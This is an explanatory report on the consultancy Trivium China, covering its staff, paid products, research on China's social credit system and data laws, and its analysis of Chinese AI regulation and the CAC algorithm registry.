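# Trivium China and its analysis of Chinese AI regulation

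## What is Trivium China, and what does it sell?

Trivium China is a consultancy that studies Chinese government policy and sells its analysis to companies, investors and governments. Trey McArver and Andrew Polk founded the firm in Beijing in 2017. Its analysts write daily notes on what Chinese authorities are doing, try to predict what they will do next, and answer clients' questions. Kendra Schaefer leads the team that covers technology, including China's rules for algorithms and artificial intelligence. Some of the firm's work has reached readers well beyond its clients, notably a report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which the US Congress created to report to it on economic and security relations with China.

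A policy consultancy reads government documents for companies whose own staff lack the time or the Chinese to do so. Its analysts find the documents that affect a client's business, explain which of them matter, and follow the people drafting the next ones. In China there is a lot to read, because rules on a single subject tend to come as many documents from many agencies. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, lists the main national documents on governing AI between July 2017 and April 2023. Their issuers include the State Council (China's cabinet), the Communist Party's Central Committee and an expert committee with ties to the science ministry. Nine bodies, including the education and culture ministries, signed guidance on online algorithms in September 2021, and four signed binding rules on recommendation algorithms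 that December. Some of the documents create legal duties and others only state principles, and at least one had no English translation when Sheehan wrote.

Regulators published a draft of the recommendation rules four months before the final text, and a draft of the later rules on synthetic media ten months before. A company that reads the draft and correctly guesses which parts will survive has those months to rework its product.

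### Founders, staff and offices

Trey McArver and Andrew Polk both sold China research to financial clients before they founded Trivium China. CBBC's *Trey McArver*, a speaker biography from the China-Britain Business Council, says that McArver moved to China in 2003 and ran public affairs at North Head, a Beijing consultancy that helps multinationals deal with government. He then became director of China research at TS Lombard, where he advised asset managers and hedge funds. Polk held the same title at a competitor, Medley Global Advisors. USCC's *Andrew Polk*, a biography from the US-China commission, says that before Medley he was resident China economist at the China Center of the Conference Board, a business research group, and that he had also worked on the US Treasury's East Asia desk. At Trivium, McArver at first covered politics and Polk covered economics. Trivium's 2025 podcast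 notes also name a third co-founder, Ether Yin, who heads policy research.

In *A new day, a new platform*, a post from about 2024, Trivium China's partners recall starting as a couple of people in a tiny office, writing a free newsletter that nobody read and wondering whether to look for paying clients. Seven years later they had 30 analysts. Trivium China has since advertised a team of 40 on an undated page, though that figure may include people who are not analysts.

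In March 2025, Trivium China listed offices in Washington, London, Shanghai and Beijing. Later lists differ. The firm's podcast description, which appeared alongside episodes from February 2026, omits London, and its recruitment page, *What we look for*, invites applications only for Beijing, Shanghai and Washington. The London office may have closed or been too small to mention. The leadership seems more stable. Polk was still introducing himself as co-founder and podcast host in late summer 2026, and there is no public sign of a sale.

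### The products

Trivium still publishes some of its work for free, including One Thing from Beijing, an email that analyzes a single policy development every weekday, and China Net Zero, a weekly on climate policy. Most of its other writing is for paying subscribers. Trivium China's *Trivium Subscriptions* lists four paid services, which differ in subject and in who may buy them. The prices below come from the firm's undated sales pages.

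| Service | What it covers | Who can buy it | List price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neopol | The main news across politics, economics, technology, farming and climate | Individuals and firms | $18 or $28 a month; $888 or $1,345 a year for a team of up to five |
| Finance | Rules on banking, insurance, securities and private equity | Individuals and firms | $75 a month for an individual, on annual billing |
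| Markets | Policy that moves interest rates, shares, commodities and the currency | Firms only | None listed |
| Tech | Semiconductors, data policy, regulation of big technology companies, online censorship | Firms only | None listed |

Neopol is Trivium China's product for general readers. The company markets it to journalists and China enthusiasts as well as corporate teams. The sales page carries an endorsement from Tom Mitchell, credited as Beijing bureau chief of the *Financial Times*. The more expensive version adds monthly in-depth pieces and lets subscribers ask analysts questions.

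The technology service matters most for AI. Trivium China's *Algorthim regulation a go-go* (the misspelling is the firm's), a note from 21 March 2022, shows the format. It first reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, had announced a special campaign on platforms' algorithms at a press conference the previous Thursday. The campaign would last until the end of the year. The note then begins to recap the CAC's earlier steps, but only subscribers can read the rest.

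Clients can also buy the analysts' time. They choose the policy issues they care about and receive tracking reports daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly. They can commission a long report, book a briefing, or keep an analyst on retainer to answer questions. Trivium also offers stakeholder mapping, which identifies the people and organisations in China that a client ought to know. It pitches these services as a way to get the whole team for less than the cost of one full-time hire.

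Trivium China's *Casting the widest possible net…* describes the reading behind the firm's notes. Analysts go through hundreds of sources a day, from national policy documents to think-tank reports and informal commentary by obscure but influential advisers. To forecast policy, they systematically collect what officials, legal scholars and scientists say in public while a policy is still under debate, on the theory that leaders are hearing the same arguments and that a small change of tone can come before a large change of rule. They also follow local governments, because a national policy may work out quite differently at the local level. The approach is qualitative, and the firm writes that "Trivium is not a quant shop," though Schaefer's team later counted China's registered AI tools.

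In the same description, the firm defended human analysts over AI tools, which it did not think could yet reliably produce better insights than people. It added that one day this would change, "and so will we". The statement is undated and may be out of date.

Trivium's most visible free product is its weekly podcast. On 6 March 2025, the host of Sinica, an English-language show about China, announced that the podcast was joining its network (Sinica Podcast, *Introducing the Trivium Podcast, now on the Sinica Network*). In the first joint episode, McArver and Polk spoke with the host just before the annual sessions of China's legislature and its advisory body, and then Polk and a colleague, Dinny McMahon, discussed what had come out of them. Sinica also took on a regular economic roundup from Polk's team. Recent episodes of Trivium's podcast last about an hour and usually feature Polk and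 one or two of the firm's specialists, on subjects from farm policy to critical minerals and chips.

The podcast also advertises the firm. Before the interview in Trivium China's late-summer 2026 episode on relations between Washington and Beijing, Polk explains that the firm advises businesses and funds, gives an address for enquiries, and asks listeners to recommend it to colleagues. He says the firm does more than it did at its founding and now covers policy towards China made in Washington, London and Brussels as well as policy made in Beijing. On the firm's site, the page for a June 2026 episode, Trivium China's *The “China Shock 2.0” fallacy* (2026), shows only part of the text, followed by a request to subscribe.

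### Kendra Schaefer and the technology team

Schaefer, who edits the daily technology note, worked in web design before moving into policy. She has lived mostly in China since 2002. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Kendra Schaefer*, an event biography, she began by building interfaces for foreign firms entering the Chinese market, then advised on how Chinese users behave and what they expect from an interface. She has consulted on more than 150 digital projects. Tuts+'s *Kendra Schaefer*, an author page on a design tutorial site, adds that she ran a digital services agency whose work for multinationals included technical support, user research and regulatory consulting.

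Schaefer's titles at Trivium changed in the same way. The Next Web's *All Articles By Kendra Schaefer* lists her as the firm's Creative Tech Director, writing about Chinese user interfaces on the side. Later, as a partner and director of technology policy research, she led a project on user behaviour in China's emerging markets and another, Social Credit Watch, that tracked the development of the country's social credit system. *Kendra Schaefer*, a later profile by the Hinrich Foundation, which works on trade policy, no longer mentions the user research. It describes her as leading the technology policy team and briefing investors, companies and governments on Chinese technology regulation, state data projects and the data behind social credit.

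This background is unusual for a policy analyst, but it is useful because many of China's AI rules are instructions about products, such as where a label goes, what a user must be able to switch off, and what a company has to disclose about the software behind a feature. Someone who has built such features for the Chinese market is well placed to judge how much work a rule will cause. That experience doesn't replace legal training, which the biographies don't mention.

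### What the business model implies

Clients who keep an analyst on call want to know things they can act on, such as whether a draft rule is likely to pass in its present form or how a local office will apply it. Trivium pitches itself as an alternative to hiring an analyst. This gives it a reason to be accurate, since a company with a product in front of a Chinese regulator soon learns whether the forecast was right, and can cancel. Trivium also has to find something to report in its daily note every weekday, so a reader should probably discount the note a little.

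Outsiders have much less evidence than clients for judging Trivium China's work. Its *Terms of Use* (2021) bars subscribers from copying or sharing the paid notes without permission, so outsiders cannot easily collect old forecasts and score them. They have to rely on the firm's free emails, podcasts, public posts and reports for public bodies, a sample that the firm had a large part in choosing. The partners wrote that they started a public blog because of "an inherent tension between charging for your work and giving it away". In the terms, the firm also describes its paid content as "personal and subjective" views, does not guarantee its accuracy, and accepts no obligation to update it. Most research contracts contain similar language, so these disclaimers reveal little about the quality of the work.

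Trivium uses its presence in China as a selling point. Its *Next-level insights on China's financial regulations* offers subscribers intelligence from a "Beijing-based team". In *Our process*, the firm says it works only with analysts who have long experience in China and can read the documents in Chinese. They watch government press conferences and go to industry events. But they live under the government they write about, and the firm needs that government's tolerance to keep its offices open. Trivium collects only public information and disclaims any use of insider material. This rule keeps investor clients from trading on secrets and presumably protects the staff too.

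The firm promises "facts, not agendas", which many clients have reason to want because they do business in China and abroad. Still, an analyst in Beijing might soften the wording or avoid a subject, and readers can't tell from the published work whether this has happened at Trivium. The firm's willingness to write for a US congressional commission is some evidence against it, since a very timid consultancy would have turned the job down.

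### The regulator and its three sets of AI rules

The CAC writes and enforces most of China's AI rules. It controlled online content before it regulated AI, and in 2023 Sheehan thought its lead might weaken as regulation moved further from that area. Controlling information is a central aim of all three sets of rules that matter most here.

The recommendation algorithm rules, in force since March 2022, cover software that selects what users see, and related uses such as setting prices and scheduling delivery workers. Platforms must favour content in line with official priorities, avoid excessive price discrimination, and let users turn off personalised recommendations.

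Chinese regulators finished the deep synthesis rules five days before the release of ChatGPT, and the rules took effect in January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. Tencent, the internet company, promoted the term as less alarming than "deepfakes". Providers must label output that could mislead the public, register users under their real names and keep content within the censorship rules.

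The generative AI measures, in force since August 2023, were a response to ChatGPT. They cover much of the same ground but focus more on chatbots and training data. The CAC's April 2023 draft required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard Sheehan thought might be impossible for a chatbot to meet. The final version is significantly less restrictive.

All three sets of rules require developers whose algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people to file with the algorithm registry, the CAC's public lists of algorithms and AI services. Developers must tell the CAC how they trained and deployed the algorithm, including which datasets they used, and complete a security assessment. The CAC publishes a limited version of each successful filing, and Schaefer's team counted these public entries in 2025.

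## What did Trivium find about China's social credit system and data laws?

China's social credit system is a collection of government files on companies and people, together with penalties for those who have seriously broken the law. A person on one of the system's blacklists may be unable to buy a plane or high-speed rail ticket, for instance. Many people outside China believe that the government also gives every citizen a score, which rises and falls with their behaviour and decides who can travel or get into a good school, but no such national score exists.

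In a podcast interview with Georgetown University, apparently from spring 2024, Schaefer said she was reading Western articles about the score in her Beijing office when she realised she had never heard anyone there mention it. Her team spent about a year reading the government's documents. She traces the myth partly to cities that ran their own points schemes. In these schemes, a resident with a clean file who also donated blood might get free bike hire or park tickets, and people without enough points only missed out on these perks.

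*China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study by the Berlin think tank MERICS, reaches broadly the same conclusions. It describes the city schemes as voluntary and similar to airline loyalty programmes, and only about 5% of people in Xiamen had activated an account. But it reports that the central government banned punishments for low scores, which suggests that some cities had at least considered them. Many people also mistook Sesame Credit, a commercial rating run by the internet company Alibaba, for the state system.

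### How the corporate system works

*China's Corporate Social Credit System* (Schaefer, 2020) explained to the US-China commission how the system treats companies. Schaefer and her colleagues used several thousand Chinese documents, including policy papers. They also read technical manuals, data catalogues and procurement records, which helped them distinguish what officials said about the system from what its databases could hold. Over the previous year, they had also spoken to executives at about 60 foreign businesses in China.

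The idea for the social credit system dates from 1999, when government researchers were looking for a way to control fraud and broken contracts that the courts couldn't handle. They borrowed from Western credit reporting, where someone who fails to pay a credit card bill may later get a worse mortgage rate. The Chinese version extends this from debts to legal obligations in general.

China's social credit system keeps a file on every company registered in the country. At least 44 state agencies and their local branches attach records to the company's identification number. These records fall into 19 categories, including tax arrears, licences, inspection results and fines. Agencies already kept 17 of the 19 before the system existed, but separately. In the 2016 national catalogue, about three quarters of the records on companies were open to the public.

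Agencies also run blacklists of companies that have committed specified violations and redlists of companies with good records. In November 2019 there were 40 national blacklists and eight redlists. The tax authority, for example, can blacklist a company that owes more than 100,000 yuan in tax. It can redlist one that has paid in full for two consecutive years and is not on any other agency's blacklist.

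Agencies have agreed to penalize companies that other agencies blacklist. A company that the agriculture ministry blacklists faces 25 kinds of sanction. The finance ministry can restrict its bids for government contracts, and the securities regulator can restrict its sale of shares and bonds. Agencies have also agreed to reward companies on each other's redlists. Construction companies on the transport ministry's redlist are entitled to 63 benefits, such as fewer inspections and faster approvals.

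Schaefer uses the example of Shanghai Husi (the report spells it "Hsui"), a subsidiary of the American food group OSI. Husi supplied McDonald's and KFC. In 2014 a local television station reported that its staff were using expired meat and falsifying production dates. A court found the company guilty in 2016 and sent the employees responsible to prison. Shanghai's market regulator revoked the company's food production licences and put it on the food safety blacklist for two years. The regulator also blacklisted the quality supervisor, the factory manager and the planning director for five years each.

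A company can usually get off a blacklist through a process called credit repair. It has to correct the violation, wait out a minimum period and apply to the agency that listed it. The agency then calls in the company's legal representative, who must promise not to repeat the offence, and checks that the problem is fixed. Husi never repaired its credit and appears to have stopped operating.

The case shows the steps clearly but is weak evidence of how much they harmed the company. Husi reportedly lost 6 billion yuan in the year after the scandal, and Schaefer writes that the share due to social credit penalties is unknown. That share was probably small, since the scandal broke in 2014 and Husi was not blacklisted until 2016. A food producer without a licence would also have had to close even if it had not been blacklisted.

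### Grades, automation and foreign companies

Schaefer rejected the common view that the social credit system's main purpose was to score companies. She found dozens of grades, perhaps hundreds, from regulators, industry associations and private rating agencies, but no formula that combined them into a single scoring system. Under the tax authority's scheme, a company starts with 100 points and can lose points for any of 95 violations. A company with arrears of 50,000 yuan or more loses 11 points, enough to drop it from an A to a B.

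A low grade usually brings closer scrutiny from the agency that issued it, but it doesn't put a company on a blacklist. Schaefer found that companies get low grades because an agency has blacklisted them, and that people often had this backwards.

She also found much less automation than Chinese officials or foreign critics had suggested. Inspectors and civil servants still entered records by hand, and the technical standards provided no way for camera footage or social media posts to enter a company's file. Some industrial zones used sensors to monitor emissions, and an abnormal reading could prompt an inspection, but an official decided on any penalty. Jeremy Daum, a Yale legal scholar who translates Chinese regulations, made a similar point alongside Schaefer in Asia Society's *The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!*, saying that the rules call for agencies to pool their data in ordinary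 spreadsheets.

The pooling was also uneven across agencies. Trivium compared ten agencies' own databases with the central database. About 89% of the customs and tax authorities' blacklist records had reached the central database, but only about 25% of the transport ministry's and none of the housing ministry's had.

MERICS also called social credit the least digitised of China's monitoring projects. Its researchers had built their own database of 1,456 national and provincial documents, so this is largely independent support. But they cite Trivium's figures on the gaps in the central files, so the two studies count as one piece of evidence on that point.

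Many foreign companies feared that China would use the system against them. Schaefer found no policy text that singled them out, and the commerce ministry had dropped a plan for a separate blacklist of foreign investors. Her team looked up 51 American multinationals and found 44 of them on the tax redlist, including Google and FedEx, which had both recently been involved in political disputes with China. Meanwhile, 1,391 state-owned enterprises were on the blacklist for ignoring court judgments.

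The tax redlist is fairly easy for a large multinational to get onto, because it can afford the staff to get its taxes right. Still, the check shows that Google and FedEx had kept their places despite political trouble. Foreign companies weren't very alarmed either. In a 2020 survey by the American Chamber of Commerce in China, 42% of members saw the system as a positive development and 8% as a negative one, while 31% said they didn't have enough information to judge the risks.

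### The risks, and where the Commission went further

Schaefer thought biased inspections were the most likely way for the system to harm American companies. Officials have a lot of discretion over which violations to pursue. An inspector who wanted to punish a foreign company could already do so without social credit, but now a penalty from one agency might lead to penalties from many.

Managers' personal files are linked to their company's, so regulators can also penalise managers for the company's violations, even those they had nothing to do with. Managers' records can affect the company in turn. One American company told Trivium that it had been kept out of a trade expo because senior staff were on blacklists for unrelated matters.

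The system could also add force to political demands. In 2018 China's aviation regulator threatened to blacklist 44 international airlines that listed Taiwan separately from China on their websites. Schaefer points out that this disagreement is really about China's policy on Taiwan and would exist without social credit.

A company can object to a blacklisting, but two multinationals told Trivium they had learned of penalties only after the deadline for appeal. Schaefer found no clear channel between the US and Chinese governments for raising disputes. World Trade Organization rules were of little use, since they mostly concern trade in goods and unfair treatment would be hard to prove. She recommended that the US Commerce Department set up an online channel where companies could report unfair treatment.

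The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published the study on a web page titled *China's Corporate Social Credit System* (2020), where it also gave its own view. It believed the system added "considerable market access risk" for foreign firms. It was especially worried that Chinese companies and trade associations could help collect data and enforce blacklists, which might let them act against foreign competitors.

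Schaefer had described such arrangements, including a 2016 agreement by eight Chinese technology companies to penalise online sellers that regulators had blacklisted for fraud. But she treated discrimination against foreign companies as a future possibility, and the commission's short statement contains no new evidence that it was happening.

MERICS gives better evidence that the system can be arbitrary. The city of Ningbo allowed its environmental department to blacklist companies for any violation it "believes" should count. Elsewhere, companies that hadn't paid small fines, one of them just 600 yuan, were on the same blacklist as companies that had defaulted on billions. These cases support Schaefer's concern about official discretion. They don't show a bias against foreigners, and MERICS says the system includes foreigners on equal terms.

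### What has changed since 2020

China still has no national social credit law. Table.Media's *New social credit law* (2022) reported that the authorities had published a draft for comment that November, but NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*, a page tracking the bill, still listed it as not enacted in January 2026. The government has kept building the system through policy documents, including one from March 2025 that contains 23 measures. China Briefing's *China’s Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* reports that blacklists are expanding in property, internet services, recruitment and energy. Schaefer had expected blacklists to spread slowly to more industries.

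Company grades have changed the most. A national standard for the general company score took effect in June 2025. In *Comprehensive Score*, an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, Zumholz (2025) counted at least 16 provincial or city systems in operation. A low score can mean more inspections and less access to public contracts, subsidies and finance, though it doesn't directly trigger punishment.

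In March 2026 China's cabinet went further with its *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026). Government agencies should now generally grade companies from A to D, and must update the grades at least once a year. A company with a D overall can't receive an A from its industry regulator. Regulators are to use their industry grades when deciding whom to inspect and may consider them when awarding subsidies. The plan also encourages banks to consider public grades when lending. Industry regulators have until the end of 2026 to clean up local grading schemes that don't follow national rules.

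Schaefer's finding about scores is therefore only partly true now. Grades still don't put companies on blacklists, but they matter more than they did in 2020, and they are no longer the separate schemes she described. A company that relied on the 2020 report today would underestimate the importance of its grade.

Credit repair is also more standardised than in 2020, when Schaefer found no single national procedure for leaving a blacklist. Under the 2026 plan, companies apply through one website, Credit China, which forwards the request to the agency responsible. 中新网's *上半年北京28.5万户经营主体完成信用修复* (2026), a report from the state-run China News Service, says that 285,000 businesses in Beijing completed the process in the first half of 2026. 经济日报's *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026), a commentary from the official *Economic Daily*, explains that the record stays after repair, with its status changed to "repaired".

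The 2026 plan also forbids local governments from using grades to justify market barriers or local protectionism, so Schaefer's finding that the policy texts don't single out foreign firms still looks right. But her evidence about how officials treat those firms in practice is six years old, and someone would need to repeat the check on the 51 multinationals before relying on it.

### Digital sovereignty and the data laws

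Trivium's technology team has also used close reading of official documents to follow China's data laws and AI filings. In the Georgetown University interview, Schaefer starts from digital sovereignty, the idea that a state has the right to control the internet within its borders. Chinese regulators take this to mean that whatever is illegal offline is illegal online. They also require users to register under their real names so someone can be held responsible for each post. Platforms and hosting companies do most of the enforcement.

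Schaefer accepts the criticism that Beijing uses digital sovereignty to justify censorship and surveillance, but she also expects other governments to write more of their own rules and gradually divide the internet. She describes the Chinese idea of privacy as "the government and I protect my data from hackers and marketers". Westerners, she says, also expect the law to protect them from the government.

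Most of the data rules that companies need to know are in two laws that took effect in 2021. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) governs how organisations handle people's data and when they can send it abroad. Schaefer says that Chinese scholars studied the European Union's privacy law closely and used it as a model, partly because Beijing didn't want incompatible rules to cut China off from global data flows. The Data Security Law classifies data by its importance to the state and restricts the more sensitive kinds.

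Tom Nunlist, an associate director in Trivium's technology team, explains China's data classification in CKGSB's *Cross-border data laws* (2025), an interview with a Chinese business school. Most business information is "general data", which companies can send abroad freely as long as they declare it. "Important data" needs a security assessment by regulators first. "National core data" can probably never leave China, though Nunlist says the government has given little indication of what it includes. He gives the example of Tesla, which wanted to use Chinese road data to train its self-driving system in the United States but had not been able to export it.

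The first data export rules proved unworkable, and in March 2024 the CAC relaxed them. It exempted many routine transfers. Geopolitechs gives the examples of cross-border shopping, hotel bookings and parcel delivery. Nunlist sees the change as a fairly direct response to complaints from business. Many smaller companies no longer had to take the more demanding compliance steps, but multinationals with a lot of customer data, or in sensitive industries, still did.

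Under the new rules, data counted as important only if a regulator had identified it as such, which was a relief to companies that had been guessing. The change also led China's free-trade zones, which had permission to experiment, to begin writing their own lists of important data. Beijing's zone added new categories to the national list for cars, so, oddly, its rules became stricter in this respect than those elsewhere.

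Businesses welcomed the March 2024 changes, according to *How Businesses Can Navigate China’s Data Regulations in 2025*, a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Schaefer, speaking a few weeks after their release, said that companies were pleased but still found the rules unclear. On 9 April 2025 the CAC published answers to common questions about data exports, which were meant to address confusion among foreign companies, according to Trivium China's *CAC offers clarifications on data export regime* (2025). John Tan, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, describes the answers as practical guidance without legal force.

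This supports Schaefer's reading, since the regulator was still explaining its rules a year later. It was a modest test, though, because companies had told her about the problem. Nunlist made a riskier forecast in March 2025. He expected the zones' lists to be merged into national ones eventually, and warned companies that a national list might be stricter than the existing rules. Global Law Experts' *How to Comply with China's Cross‑border Data Transfer Rules in 2026* (2026) reports that February 2026 guidance on automotive data has left companies less room for error. That fits his warning for one industry, but a general national list would test it better.

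## How has Trivium read China's AI rules, and what did its count of registered tools show?

In August 2022 the CAC published its first 30 algorithm filings. They described software behind some of China's most popular apps, from companies such as Alibaba, the delivery firm Meituan and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Internet companies usually treat such software as a trade secret, so reporters asked Schaefer how much the filings revealed.

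She thought the companies had disclosed little, at least publicly. According to Computing's *Chinese tech giants share algorithms with the Government*, she told the BBC that the data looked surface level and that the companies didn't seem to have uploaded the algorithms themselves. She told McGregor (2022), in *China’s Big Tech built some of the world’s most powerful algorithms*, that it was unclear how much of the code the CAC would end up seeing.

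Four months later, Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, compared the public filings with the registry's user manual. A public filing was usually one page with six short answers. The filing for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, described a method that an outsider could have guessed, in which the algorithm adds up how much people search for, discuss and spread a topic, then multiplies the total by an interaction rate.

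The manual called for companies to submit much more in private, including the source of each training dataset, a security self-assessment and whether the algorithm used biometric or other personal information. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies had to hand over code. Schaefer was therefore right about the public filings, and right not to assume, as some observers had, that the government now had the code.

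She was less careful when she told McGregor that she knew of no other country with a public list of "every piece of code" behind people's online decisions. The list had 30 entries and did not include any code. Britain had also launched a public register in November 2021, but it covers tools used by government, as Pi, Li and Singh (2026) explain in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, and it had fewer than ten entries in 2022. China's list does seem to have been new for commercial platforms.

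### The 2023 draft on generative AI

In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules on generative AI, and later that month Schaefer discussed them on the Sinica podcast with Jeremy Daum, a Yale legal scholar. In the transcript, The China Project's *China’s draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*, she traces each set of AI rules to what worried officials when they wrote it.

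One worry behind the recommendation rules was delivery work. If one driver runs red lights and arrives in 15 minutes, the algorithm may allow the next driver only 15 minutes. Officials wrote the deep synthesis rules because they were worried about deepfakes. Schaefer says that in both cases they regulated what an algorithm does, not the product it appears in. The deep synthesis rules therefore already covered chatbots when ChatGPT came out, though hardly anyone had been thinking about chatbots. She thinks the new draft was needed because ChatGPT raised questions about training data that the older rules didn't address. Daum also saw little difference between the two definitions, and was surprised by an update so soon after the deep synthesis rules took effect.

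Schaefer compares Chinese regulators to startups, which release something unfinished and fix it later. A one-party state can revise a rule without another round of political argument, so its regulators can risk publishing one that is vague or too strict.

Schaefer and Daum thought the draft was too strict. Its requirement that training data be accurate would have ruled out training on the open internet. Schaefer expected companies to complain, and said readers would be able to infer the companies' complaints from the final text.

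That is more or less what happened. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by Sun and Zeng, compares the two versions. The final version only requires companies to take effective measures to improve the quality of their data. The CAC also dropped the fines and exempted organisations that don't offer their AI to the public. Sun and Zeng attribute several of the changes to comments from legal experts and industry, including Baidu and SenseTime.

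Schaefer had also suggested that companies would mostly use generative AI for narrow business purposes at first. For example, a carmaker could train a system on its own customer records, which it could vouch for and regulators could check. But by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the rules took effect, eleven companies had reportedly received approval to offer generative AI to the public. Daum's forecast was closer, as he thought people wanted AI content too much for the rules to keep it off social media. But Schaefer had said that her forecast depended on the final text, and the CAC then relaxed the requirement she had based it on.

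The final rules gave less support to her view of privacy. She argued that Chinese internet policy nearly always combines censorship with real protection for consumers, and that the government has every reason to protect people's data from companies. The draft had banned AI providers from profiling users based on what they typed, but Sun and Zeng found that the regulator had dropped this safeguard from the final version within three months. The PIPL still applied, so users kept some protection.

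### Labels and later rules

Schaefer also doubted in 2023 that labels on AI-generated text would work, because copying a chatbot's answer into another program removes the label. Daum pointed out that the rules also called for a hidden technical mark, so that officials could trace content to the tool that produced it. Schaefer linked this to China's real-name registration rules. She expected the CAC to settle the details by telling individual companies what to change, and perhaps to write clearer rules later.

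The clearer rules came in March 2025. Trivium China's *CAC finalizes AI labeling rules* (2025) explains that they specify the metadata and watermarks companies must add to each type of content, and that companies had until 1 September to comply. The CAC released a mandatory technical standard alongside them. Trivium thought this showed closer coordination between policymakers and engineers, because a rule and its standard rarely come out together, though one joint release is weak evidence for that. Trivium also argued that Chinese AI rules would almost certainly emphasize tracing content more than rules elsewhere, because regulators fear that AI will produce material that breaks the censorship rules.

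Some large companies still weren't complying in spring 2026. Trivium China's *CAC names and shames ByteDance over AI labeling* (2026) reports that on 28 April the regulator publicly criticised ByteDance for failing to label AI content in three products, including the video editor CapCut. This problem is more basic than the one Schaefer raised, because ByteDance hadn't applied the labels properly in the first place.

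The CAC now describes its own methods much as she did in 2023. In June 2026 its legal bureau explained its reasoning for new rules on human-like AI services, and Trivium China's *CAC pursues “small, fast, flexible” approach to AI regulation* (2026) takes its title from the bureau's argument. Other agencies are writing AI rules too. Trivium China's *New AI ethics review rules include “high-risk” activity list* (2026) covers trial measures for reviewing the ethics of AI research, which ten science and technology regulators issued in April 2026. This fits Sheehan's expectation that the CAC's lead would shrink as regulation moved away from online content.

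Schaefer made a bolder forecast on the Trivium China podcast in July 2026. After Xi Jinping gave a speech supporting open-source AI but also calling for stronger safeguards, she expected domestic AI regulation to increase very sharply. She hypothesized that regulators might let a company offer a new model online immediately but require a security assessment or licence before it released the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Chinese companies often publish these weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's help. Her hypothesis is specific enough for outsiders to check.

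### How Schaefer counted the tools

The CAC publishes its registry as batches of Word documents, which nobody can search as a whole. In April 2025, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised foreign observers with a model that rivalled the best Western ones, Schaefer combined the CAC's deep synthesis list and its newer list for generative AI services in a single spreadsheet. She put it online with her analysis, Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, and asked readers to send corrections.

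She calls each entry a generative algorithmic tool, or GAT. A GAT can be a large language model like DeepSeek's or a program that makes product pictures for online shops. The CAC's records give each tool's name, owner, province and approval date, and usually a short description. They also show whether the tool is for consumers or for other developers to build into their own products.

Schaefer added the sector each tool serves and whether its owner has ties to the state. She didn't trust herself to sort thousands of tools consistently, so she had DeepSeek's model assign each one to a single sector and then checked 500 of the results. For state ties, she queried Chinese government databases in batches and verified a sample. She calls the findings preliminary and says there are probably small errors.

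| Group | Tools | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All registered tools, April 2025 | 3,739 | 100% |
| On the deep synthesis list | 3,234 | 86% |
| On the generative AI list | 505 | 14% |
| For business customers | 1,104 | 30% |
| Owner has ties to the state | about 834 | 22% |
| Owner is a foreign multinational | 19 | 0.5% |
| In Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang or Jiangsu | 2,978 | 80% |

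The total may be slightly high because the CAC's system produces some duplicates. The tools belonged to 2,353 named companies, which Schaefer rounded down to about 2,000 to allow for subsidiaries. The CAC was approving another 250 to 300 tools a month.

An entry generally means a tool has passed some kind of review. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes Sheehan's view that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing, accepting a model only once they were satisfied it was safe. Pi and colleagues report that developers of large models go through repeated consultations and tests with local CAC offices. But an entry doesn't show whether anyone uses the tool. Companies have to report monthly user numbers to the CAC, which doesn't publish them.

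### What the numbers can and can't show

Alibaba had 66 entries, more than any other company, and DeepSeek had three. Alibaba's entries included a customer service chatbot for its shopping site, a program that writes minutes of video meetings, and one that generates dance videos. A company with many apps and subsidiaries files many times, whether or not it does original research. Schaefer makes the same point about the games company NetEase, which had 37 entries but, as far as she knew, was doing nothing revolutionary in AI.

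Even the ranking of companies depends on the counting method. Pi and colleagues put Tencent first with 33 entries, and Alibaba isn't in their top five. Their ranking probably differs from Schaefer's because they counted each registered company separately, while Schaefer grouped subsidiaries under their parent.

To find the more serious developers, Schaefer looked at the 1,104 tools for business customers, which came from roughly 650 companies. She reasoned that a company doing advanced work would probably sell other developers access to it. But a company can also sell access to a lightly modified copy of someone else's model, and she suspected that most of the 971 tools with "large model" in their names were such copies.

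Her main conclusion was that Chinese companies were still competing over basic AI technology and had not yet moved on to applications for particular industries. She based this on two categories, multimedia (1,114 tools) and general-purpose AI (939), which together make up about 55% of the total. But the multimedia category includes face-swapping apps, voice changers and noise reduction, and many of these are applications in the ordinary sense. General-purpose AI alone makes up only 25%. The sector count is therefore weak support for her conclusion, though it may still be right, since most of the big technology companies were building their own models.

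Among specific industries, education had the most tools, with 222, followed by health with 203. Schaefer thought competition was fiercest in health, where at least ten major Chinese companies and institutions had registered tools. Agriculture had only 11, which surprised her given the size of the market.

The 22% figure for state ties includes both China's central state-owned companies and private companies in which a government fund holds a small stake. Schaefer counted Huawei and ByteDance as private and acknowledged that others might not. She found little original work at the central state-owned companies apart from China Mobile. PetroChina, for example, built its oil and gas model with help from China Mobile, Huawei and the speech technology company iFlytek. State research laboratories were doing much more advanced work, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates had at least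 30 tools.

The study gives the three state telecoms companies a total of 75 tools, but its figures for China Mobile (41), China Telecom (38) and China Unicom (six) add up to 85. The ten extra tools are only about 1% of the state-affiliated group, so the 22% figure hardly changes. The sector figures add up to the full 3,739, but the provincial ones come to 3,726, perhaps because some central state companies' models aren't registered under a province.

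Schaefer found that just 13 foreign companies had registered tools. Of these, only the Australian design company Canva had registered one for business customers. The others were adding AI to services they already sold in China, as IKEA did with a shopping assistant in its app.

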